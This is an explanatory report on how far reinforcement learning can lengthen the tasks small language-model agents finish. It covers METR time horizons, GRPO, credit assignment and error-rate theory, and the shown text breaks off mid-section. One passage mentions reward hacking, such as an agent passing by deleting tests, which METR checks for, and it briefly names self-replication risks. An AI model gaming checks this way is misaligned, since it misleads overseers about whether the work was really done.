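# Small language models, reinforcement learning and long tasks: how much size does an agent need?

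## What counts as a small model and a long task

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text before it. Its abilities depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and some models have a thousand or more times as many parameters as others. When software lets a model run commands or call other programs, and feeds the results back to it, the model becomes an agent and can work on tasks that need many actions in a row. Developers now train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

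The agents that finish the longest tasks come from a few companies that rent out access to them. By contrast, anyone can download a small model, run it on a single machine and retrain it, so it is cheap to use and nobody can recall it after its release. How long a task such a model can learn to finish therefore matters for both cost and safety.

### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a billing program charge some customers twice. The harness, the software around the model, puts the request in the model's context (the text the model can currently read), along with a description of the available tools. Here the only tool is a shell, which lets a user type commands to a computer.

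The model writes a command that runs the project's automatic tests. The harness executes it and adds the error message to the context. The model's next command opens the file named in the error message, and the one after that changes a line. The model runs the tests again and gets a new failure, because another function in the same file relied on the old behaviour. It corrects that function and runs the tests once more. They pass, and the model ends the run.

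A turn is one action together with the environment's response, so this repair took six turns. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout. Only text carried over from one turn to the next, including the model's first, incomplete fix.

A model's score also depends on the harness it runs in. When METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, moved its tests to new software in January 2026, it compared five models on the same tasks under the old and new set-ups. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly lower under the new one, which METR took as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts.

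### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is named for its 122 billion total parameters and the roughly 10 billion that are active for each token.

The total parameter count determines how much space the model takes up, and the active count determines how much computation each token needs. The router chooses which parameters to use at every token, so the machine has to keep all 122 billion available, which takes 244 gigabytes at two bytes each. The arithmetic per token is close to that of a dense model with 10 billion parameters. No accepted formula combines the two counts into a single size that predicts how capable the model is.

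There is also no agreed limit for "small". In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 counted as large with 1.5 billion parameters. Some writers now use "small" only for models that run on a phone, while others include anything that fits on one server. The limit shifts as hardware improves and as better training makes models of a given size more capable. In this report, a small model is one with up to about 32 billion parameters in total. This cutoff is arbitrary but practical. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes 64 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it can fit on a good gaming card. Because the limit applies to total parameters, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is not small, even though it uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token.

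### Turns, steps and human time

People measure the length of a task in at least three ways, by turns, steps or the time a person would need, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The billing repair took six turns. It required perhaps a dozen steps, where a step is one necessary elementary operation, such as finding the faulty line or working out the right condition. A competent programmer new to the project might have spent twenty minutes on it.

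These numbers do not always rise and fall together. An agent can rename 500 files in 500 turns, or in one turn by writing a short script. Finding a flaw in an encryption routine may take two days of work, even if the fix changes only one line. A high turn count can also be a symptom of failure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read through 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and attributed 12 of them to the model repeating actions that had already failed.

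The number of turns determines how much text accumulates in the context and how expensive a training run becomes. Theories of how errors accumulate use steps as their unit. Of the three measures, only human working time puts a debugging job and a data-cleaning job on the same scale, which is why METR based its measure on it.

The agent's own running time is a separate measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also does not count bulk work as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes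 sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues described the method using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

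Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed attempts that came to 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt cannot distort much. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. To these results the researchers fitted a curve:

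p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each agent, the fit finds h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t) raised to the power β, so they are even when t equals h. An agent with a horizon of 214 minutes and a β of 1 would succeed on about 78% of one-hour tasks and 31% of eight-hour ones.

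The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% success rate is odds of four to one, which the agent reaches at a task length of h divided by 4^(1/β). With a β of 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. The gap can be wider still. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first measured values as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of only about 0.6. With a curve that flat, a model completes some very long tasks but still fails a fair number of short ones. The 80% horizon is therefore the more useful figure for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking all of it.

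Tasks of the same length differ a lot in what they demand, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The frontier values, and how far to trust them

In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. On the older set of tasks, METR's estimate for the same model was 138 minutes. The estimate changed because METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or dropped some of the old ones.

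In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its curve-fitting. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She added that she did not take the number literally, and the 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Vesti.ru's *Назван главный риск при поручении длинных задач ИИ-агентам* reports an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested that same month.

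When METR added that model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If a model succeeds at most of the tasks, the data barely constrain the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the Mythos figure is best read as a lower bound.

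In November 2026, METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks than before in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. This figure is third-hand, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

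Two reanalyses suggest caution about any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The rate at which horizons double barely changed, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This matters especially for weaker models, because a modest improvement in ability can greatly increase their measured horizon.

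METR's tasks may not resemble real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed had no background knowledge of them. On some of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers, so a task's "human time" depends heavily on who does it. OpenAI's measurements on its own research, in *Research acceleration* (2026), are lower than METR's. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. METR already accepts part of this criticism, describing its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and the remaining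 dispute is about extrapolating from the chart. The measure is still useful for comparing models on the same tasks, which is how this report uses it.

METR's measurements of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview cannot show how much size matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how many parameters these models have. The companies' models have achieved longer time horizons with each release, but size, training data, training method and harness may all have changed at once, and outsiders cannot separate their effects. To study the effect of size, researchers have to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. METR has measured a few of those as well.

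### Finishing a task, keeping to a goal, and doing harm

A time horizon measures whether the agent finished, but not whether it kept to its goal along the way. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model abandoned the task too early in 16, while only two consisted of repeated failed actions. Those 16 tasks may also have been too hard for o1, since its failures came from harder problems than GPT-4's, but stopping early is a different fault from getting the reasoning wrong. An agent can also pass without keeping to its goal. The billing agent, for example, could have made every test pass by deleting the tests. METR checks its runs for such tricks, known as reward hacking, because an automatic scorer can count them as successes.

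A long task is not necessarily a dangerous one. An agent can spend a week converting an old database to a new format without harming anyone, but it can send a file of passwords to a stranger with one command. How dangerous an agent is depends on the task, what the agent can access, and whether a person or the model's own tendencies steer it towards damage. Length does matter for the risks that Kwa and colleagues discuss, such as developing weapons or self-replication outside human control, because these involve many steps that depend on one another.

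That leaves two questions about small models. How much longer a task can training teach a model of fixed size to finish? And what still requires more parameters once training is as good as anyone can make it? The first is easier to answer, because a single small model that finishes a task shows that its size is sufficient for it. A small model that fails may just have been trained poorly, so showing that size is the limit requires comparing models of several sizes trained in the same way.

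## How reinforcement learning trains a model to act over many turns

Reinforcement learning for agents starts from a model that can already follow instructions and call tools. An automatic check tests whether the model's solution is correct, so nobody has to write out a correct one. The most common method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics.

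### One training cycle

Suppose the task is to fix the billing bug that charges customers twice. The training software makes eight copies of the faulty project and runs the model on each. The model picks each token at random, choosing more likely tokens more often, so the eight attempts diverge. In one, the agent opens the right file at once, while in another it edits a settings file unrelated to the bug. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout, and the eight rollouts form a group.

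The project's tests then run in every copy. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any of them fails. From these rewards the software works out each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, n is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. If two of the eight repairs succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The rarer outcome in a group always gets more weight per rollout. If seven of the eight had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 0.38, and the one failure −2.65.

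Finally, the software changes the model's parameters to increase the sum of A_i · log π(token | context) over all the tokens the model wrote, where π is the probability the model gives to a token. This makes the tokens in the two successful repairs a little more likely and those in the six failures a little less likely. The sum excludes error messages and file contents from the shell, because the model didn't choose them. The updated model then produces the next group of rollouts, and the process repeats.

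A training run repeats this for many tasks at once. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. Each update used 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, or 2,880 attempts of up to 50 turns each. Over 90 updates, the model made about 259,000 attempts.

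An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate at each point in a rollout how likely the agent is to succeed. GRPO avoids training a critic by using the group's average instead. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that doing without the critic makes training less stable on long tasks. GRPO was stable over a few turns but prone to sudden collapse over many, while PPO trained steadily but slowly because the critic needs time to become useful.

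### Why small models stall

If all eight repairs fail, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The eight attempts have used up computing time, and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all eight succeed. A group carries signal only when it contains both outcomes. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

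P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

where pⁿ is the chance that all n rollouts succeed and (1 − p)ⁿ the chance that all of them fail. Pu and colleagues call this the signal coverage of a task.

| Success rate of one rollout | Coverage with 8 rollouts | Coverage with 32 rollouts | Group size for about 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | 4 |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 32 |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 160 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 1,600 |

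Small models tend to start in the lower rows. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating or cleaning an object. With a plain prompt and no further training, the model completed 4% of the chores overall and none of the longest ones.

The few successes also give an imprecise training signal. A single success in a group of n has an advantage of √(n − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight, and this applies to every token in the rollout. If the agent searched aimlessly for ten turns and then found the bug by luck, training reinforces the aimless search as strongly as the discovery. Pu and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers found the hardest tasks harmful and removed them from training. But in Pu and colleagues' own run,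 with groups of 32, removing the hardest tasks lowered the final score by 6 points.

When p is zero, the model learns nothing from outcome rewards on that task, however large the group. It can still learn from other tasks, and some of what it learns may carry over. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on SciWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Before training, the model solved only 1.5% of the test tasks, and training with outcome rewards alone raised this to 50.5%. Its score on tests of electrical conductivity rose from 0% to 59%. On the chemistry-mixing tasks, it scored zero both before and after training, while OpenAI's o3 solved 40% of them. That category seems to contain only about five test tasks, so it is a weak example of the limit, but it fits the formula.

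Training can therefore still work when success is very rare at first, provided the successes are spread over tasks that share skills. Later in training, more groups provide no signal because all their rollouts succeed. In Pu and colleagues' logs, groups in which every rollout failed had vanished after about ten updates. Groups in which every rollout succeeded then became common, and the hardest tasks were the last to produce groups with both successes and failures.

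### Making success more frequent

The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins. A larger model or a person solves some tasks, and the small model learns to imitate those solutions until it succeeds often enough for its groups of attempts to include both successes and failures. Good demonstrations are expensive, though, and Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, warn that too much imitation narrows the range of actions a model will try afterwards. Imitation alone is also less effective than reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model on ideal solutions to the ALFWorld chores, it reached 43%, against 73% for the same model trained by GRPO. Ideal solutions contain no mistakes, so they don't show the model how to recover from its own.

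A second way is to sample more. Pu and colleagues suggest measuring the untrained model's success rate on the hardest tasks and choosing the group size from

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

where τ is the coverage wanted. For 80% coverage at a success rate of 5%, this gives 32. The calculation treats rollouts as independent and takes p from a small sample, so they use it as a rough minimum. In their test, cutting the group from 32 to 8 cost 16.4 points. The smaller run also saw only a quarter as many rollouts in total, so part of that loss may come from having less data.

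A task with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many rollouts. Each rollout also takes more compute when the task is longer. For this reason, Pu and colleagues cut the group size to 16 when they moved from AppWorld to repairing real software.

Yuan and colleagues changed the environment and kept the model and training method the same. Early in training, the environment sometimes added a hint about the next action, such as a suggestion to enter the laboratory. Halfway through, it replaced the hints with fuller descriptions of the current situation, for example that one end of a circuit still had no power. The order matters because a model early in training can follow an instruction before it can use extra facts. They tested models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on SciWorld and on BFCL, a benchmark of conversations in which the agent calls software functions. Training with the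 richer feedback raised scores on tests without it by an average of 2.82 points across both sizes and three training algorithms. The reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they are all somewhat inflated.

Hints made the 4-billion-parameter model worse at handling requests that lack necessary information, where the agent should ask the user for it. This happened under all three algorithms, with the largest drop from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to follow cues instead of questioning them. The 8-billion-parameter model held steady or improved on the same test, so the harm isn't inevitable. Someone also has to build the hints, which is easy in a simulation that keeps track of the solution and much harder on a live website.

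### Credit for parts of a task

Another way to handle rare success is to give partial credit. If a repair passes nine of ten tests, the reward can be 0.9 instead of 0. The model can then learn from the differences between better and worse rollouts, even in a group where none fully succeeds. But the partial score can measure the wrong thing. Most of a billing program's tests probably pass before anyone touches the double charge, so an agent that does nothing could earn 0.9, and one that breaks something halfway through a correct repair would earn less.

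With large groups, partial credit seems to matter little. Pu and colleagues retrained their model with the fraction of tests passed as its reward, and it scored 1.8 points lower than with an all-or-nothing reward. The difference is about three of the 168 test tasks, with one run per reward, so the two rewards did about equally well.

Even with partial credit, a whole rollout gets one score, which becomes a bigger problem as tasks get longer. If the billing agent finds the faulty function on turn 3 but ruins the repair on turn 40, GRPO lowers the probability of both actions equally. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. Wang and colleagues examined actions that their model took in identical situations during GRPO training. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions had received positive advantages in some rollouts and negative ones in others,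 so much of the learning signal cancelled out.

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect mathematically. The group's average reward estimates the chance of success at the start of the task, but that chance changes as the agent works. It might be 25% at the start, 80% once the agent has found the faulty function and 5% once it has deleted the wrong file. GRPO uses the 25% as its baseline throughout. The extra noise in the update grows with the square of the gap between this fixed baseline and the best one for the agent's current situation, and in their search experiments the gap could widen as they allowed more turns. A good critic would track the changing chance of success, which helps explain why PPO is steady.

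Wang and colleagues avoid a critic by dividing the task at milestones. In ALFWorld, milestones include picking up the right object and heating it. Software detects each milestone and cuts the rollout into segments. Within a segment that ends in a milestone, each action earns a reward that shrinks by 5% for every turn before the milestone, so an action three turns earlier earns 0.95³, or 86%, of the full amount. The method compares each segment only with other rollouts that reached the same milestone and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. As a result, a mistake on turn 40 can no longer cancel all the credit for a good action on turn 3.

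Under GRPO, 39% to 47% of rollouts reached at least one milestone but earned no reward. Training with milestones raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on the longest chores from 53.5% to 92.9%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 64.7% to 90.0%. Across all the chores, the smaller model trained with milestones beat the larger one trained with plain GRPO, by 91.4% to 77.6%. On ScienceWorld, the same science simulation as SciWorld, it came close, with 45.3% against 49.1%. On these tasks, a better training signal helped about as much as having four or five times the parameters.

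These are short tasks by the standards of software work. ALFWorld's "long" chores are those whose best solution takes more than seven actions. The method also needs milestones that a program can recognise. When Wang and colleagues cut the rollouts at random points rather than at milestones, the score fell to 74.2%, barely above GRPO's. When they kept the milestone rewards but dropped the reward for finishing, it fell to 23.4%, because the agent learned to collect milestones on rollouts that went on to fail. Debugging seldom offers such clear milestones. In the billing repair, the first correct edit produced a new test failure, which a simple progress detector could easily have marked as a setback.

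Other methods work out credit from the rollouts themselves. GiGPO finds situations that several rollouts passed through and compares what the agent did next. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reached 86.1% on ALFWorld with the smaller model. But it depends on situations recurring, which happens less as rollouts get longer and more varied.

Hindsight methods compare how often an action appears in successful rollouts with how often it appears in all rollouts. Suppose the agent opens the billing module early in 30% of all its attempts but 60% of its successful ones. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these rates, 2, equals the chance of success after that action divided by the overall chance of success. The agent is therefore twice as likely as average to succeed after opening the module early, so the action deserves credit even in a rollout that later failed.

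The difficulty with language models is that an agent rarely words the same action the same way twice. Jiang and colleagues use a separate pretrained network to place similar actions close together, so that two differently worded searches for the same fact count as nearly the same. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the agent's own model to judge its actions based on the outcome. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that this requires an extra pass of the model and proposes a direct formula instead.

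Hindsight relies on past successes, so on its own it cannot help a model that has none. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) describes a method that tries to get more use out of each success. When a rollout reaches a situation where an earlier rollout found a successful action, the software starts a branch with that action and the agent continues from there. This produces more successes and a direct comparison between the branch and its parent.

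It is still unclear whether finer credit is necessary when groups are large enough. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same training configuration, so their results don't show how well GRPO would have done with more rollouts. Pu and colleagues show that one model can improve a great deal on outcome rewards alone, but it took a quarter of a million attempts. For someone with less computing power or longer tasks, finer credit may be the only practical choice.

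### Policy drift

A model can also improve early in training and then get worse. Few environments have reliable automatic checks, so researchers train on the same tasks repeatedly, as Pu and colleagues did with 90 AppWorld tasks. This repetition can make the model's behaviour diverge from what the training method assumes about it, a problem they call policy drift. They retrained their model several times, changing one setting in each run, to measure how much each cause reduced performance.

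One reason learning can stop is that the model's actions lose variety. Every update makes the actions that worked more likely, until the model does nearly the same thing in every rollout. Each group of rollouts then contains only successes or only failures, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. The usual correction is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. A run without the penalty did as well as one with it for about 70 updates. Then the variety of its actions collapsed and its score on the development tasks stalled at 81.6%, while the run with the penalty kept improving, to 87.3%. On the test tasks, the run without the penalty scored 7 points lower. Other researchers have dropped the penalty with good results, but they had a steady supply of new tasks.

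Stale rollouts are another cause. Since rollouts take a lot of compute, trainers often split a batch into parts and make one update with each. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from an earlier version of the model. Methods such as PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they limit how far that ratio can affect the update. Pu and colleagues avoid the problem by making one update per batch and then discarding the rollouts. Splitting each batch into two lowered their score by 17.4 points, more than any other change they tried. Because splitting is standard practice and each setting had only one run, the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on a loss that large.

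The original GRPO can also favour short rollouts, because it averages the update over the tokens of each rollout first and then over the rollouts. If one successful repair contains 2,000 tokens written by the model and another contains 20,000 because the agent made several mistakes and recovered from them, each token in the long repair counts a tenth as much as one in the short repair. But the long repair holds the examples of recovering from errors that an agent needs for long tasks. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch at once corrects this. Without this change, the final score fell by 5.4 points.

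Jiang and colleagues describe another source of instability. Over many rounds of tool output, a model increasingly produces odd tokens that it had given a very low probability. The slope of log π, where π is the token's probability, is 1/π, so these tokens can cause very large changes to the parameters. This would explain why removing rollouts that contain them can prevent training from collapsing. Infrastructure failures can also harm training. If a server crashes during a correct repair, the rollout looks like a failure. Pu and colleagues therefore exclude a rollout when the server was at fault, but keep it when the agent's own code caused the crash.

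### Lengthening tasks during training

If long rollouts rarely succeed and are hard to learn from, it makes sense to begin with short ones. Xi and colleagues tested this on a task in which the agent answers questions by querying a search engine. With a limit of ten turns from the start, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. With a limit of five, it trained steadily but soon stopped improving. They therefore started with a low limit and raised it in stages, so that the agent first learned to solve the easy tasks efficiently and got more turns once it could use them.

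The researchers applied the method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B without supervised fine-tuning first. They tested it in five environments: WebArena, which contains working copies of websites; Deep Search, the question-answering task; TextCraft, a crafting game; BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions; and SciWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, along with results for a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family.

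| Environment | 7B, untrained | 7B, plain training | 7B, growing turn limit | 3B, plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| Deep Search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 25.8 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 75.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| SciWorld | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 22.5 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Growing limits added between 2 and 6.5 points, and some of that may be chance. The WebArena scores imply a test set of about 50 tasks, so the gain there amounts to two tasks. The method's higher scores in all five environments are more convincing evidence.

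Xi and colleagues conclude that training is more promising than adding parameters, because their 7-billion-parameter model beat a 72-billion-parameter model in every environment. But only the 7-billion-parameter model was trained for these environments, and a larger model given the same training might have pulled ahead again. Their results with a 3-billion-parameter model suggest this. It matched the plainly trained 7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI but solved fewer than half as many tasks on SciWorld. The training algorithm also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE++, a simpler method, in all three environments where they compared the two.

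Ten turns is still a short task. A task that takes hundreds of turns produces more text than fits in the model's context, and a single rollout can take half a day. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, worked on such tasks with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters in total and so isn't a small model. Their main benchmark was PaperBench, in which an agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results. They used the version that grades only the code, which another language model scores against a detailed list of requirements.

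They first fine-tuned the model on thousands of solutions by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These solutions were too long for the model's context, so they cut each one into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the same pinned text, which contained the instructions and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by a stretch of later work. This taught the model to continue a task partway through, when it could see the goal but not much of the earlier work.

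Reinforcement learning followed, with time limits of two, four and then six hours. An agent that ran out of time still received a score for the code it had written, which all-or-nothing rewards would not allow. The software cut these rollouts into overlapping pieces too, and treated each piece as a separate example when comparing scores. Waiting for every rollout to finish would have left expensive hardware idle, so the software carried unfinished rollouts over into the next round. Parts of them therefore came from an earlier version of the model, which is the staleness Pu and colleagues took care to avoid.

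The fine-tuning on split solutions raised the average PaperBench score from 38.6 to 55.9. It also lengthened the average run from 115 turns to 733, and from about an hour and a half to almost nine hours. Reinforcement learning then raised the average score to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 as the time limit grew. This added 6.7 points in total, with scores rising on 14 of the 20 papers and falling on six. Most of the gain in score, and the longer runs, therefore came from imitating a stronger model.

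The benefit of this training carried over only weakly to other work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the model solved 304 before reinforcement learning and 314 after. On the hard tasks of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, it went from solving 7 of 48 to 8. KLong shows that training on split rollouts can keep an agent working for hours, but Liu and colleagues report results for only one base model, so the paper doesn't establish how small a model could learn to do the same.

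## Theory and controlled tests of how error rates limit task length

A small improvement in accuracy at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent is able to finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the arithmetic. They assume that a model gets every step right with the same probability p, that a mistake at one step does not make another more likely, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting through H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to the success rate s that the user requires gives the step horizon:

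p^H = s, so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), a model with 90% accuracy has a horizon of 7 steps, one with 99% has 69, and one with 99.9% has 693. When mistakes are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the horizon. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish a model with 99% accuracy from one with 99.9%, but the second can complete tasks ten times as long.

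### When the agent can repair its mistakes

Real agents can often recover from mistakes, as the billing agent did when a failed test exposed its incomplete first fix. Suppose an agent with 99% step accuracy repairs 80% of its mistakes. Its chance of a fatal mistake at each step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to about 347. Without recovery, it would need 99.8% step accuracy to reach the same horizon.

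| Step accuracy | Horizon if every mistake is fatal | Horizon if the agent repairs 80% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 35 |
| 98% | 35 | 173 |
| 99% | 69 | 347 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 3,466 |

These figures are rounded up, assume a 50% success rate, and ignore the extra steps that repairs take. They show why training in recovery can partly make up for a model's smaller size. A small model with 98% accuracy that repairs most of its mistakes will complete longer tasks than a larger one with 99% accuracy that repairs none. Reinforcement learning is well suited to teaching recovery because the model practises on rollouts that contain its own mistakes.

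But an agent can only fix the mistakes it notices. A failing test reveals a bad edit, but misreading a customer record may produce no error message. Consistent with this, Kwa and colleagues found in METR's transcripts that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than GPT-4 had, but still struggled in environments without clear feedback.

### How slow gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

More training compute also reduces mistakes, but slowly. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. They derive this from scaling laws, which describe how errors in predicting text shrink as compute grows. Each halving would barely change a test score that is already close to 100%, but it doubles the step horizon however low the error rate already is. The horizon therefore grows exponentially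 if compute does.

Whether cheaper models catch up then depends on what their users need. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two programmers with coding agents. One checks the work every few hours and wants the highest possible success rate for each stretch. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so a developer with a fixed budget eventually gets close to the leaders as hardware and algorithms improve. The other wants an agent that can finish the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. That length has no upper limit, and the developer who keeps spending more stays ahead.

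The argument compares training budgets, not parameter counts, but it suggests that small models may likewise come to match the largest ones on tasks of any fixed length while falling further behind in the longest task they can finish.

If doubling the horizon takes an estimated 90 times as much training compute, more compute alone cannot explain METR's trend. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons doubled about every 207 days, and training compute grew far less than ninetyfold in each of those periods. Most of the increase in horizons probably came from improvements that scaling laws for text prediction don't measure well, such as reinforcement learning and better use of tools.

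### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's tasks do not divide neatly into steps, so testing the formula against them requires another unit. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human working time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call such a chance a hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, just as a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% time horizon T is the agent's half-life:

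success rate = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the time a human would take to do the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Similarly, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to get through both days' work.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. If these predictions held, they would suggest that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering when one fails.

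Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These fitted roughly as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, though he made no formal comparison and called the evidence suggestive. On an exponential curve, the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about four times as long, at 59 minutes compared with 15.

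The ratios of four to six across METR's models, and of almost eleven for Claude Opus 4.5, fit a constant hazard less well. Human results fit it even worse. People completed about half of METR's 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would imply a success rate of 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis. New fits to METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

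success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

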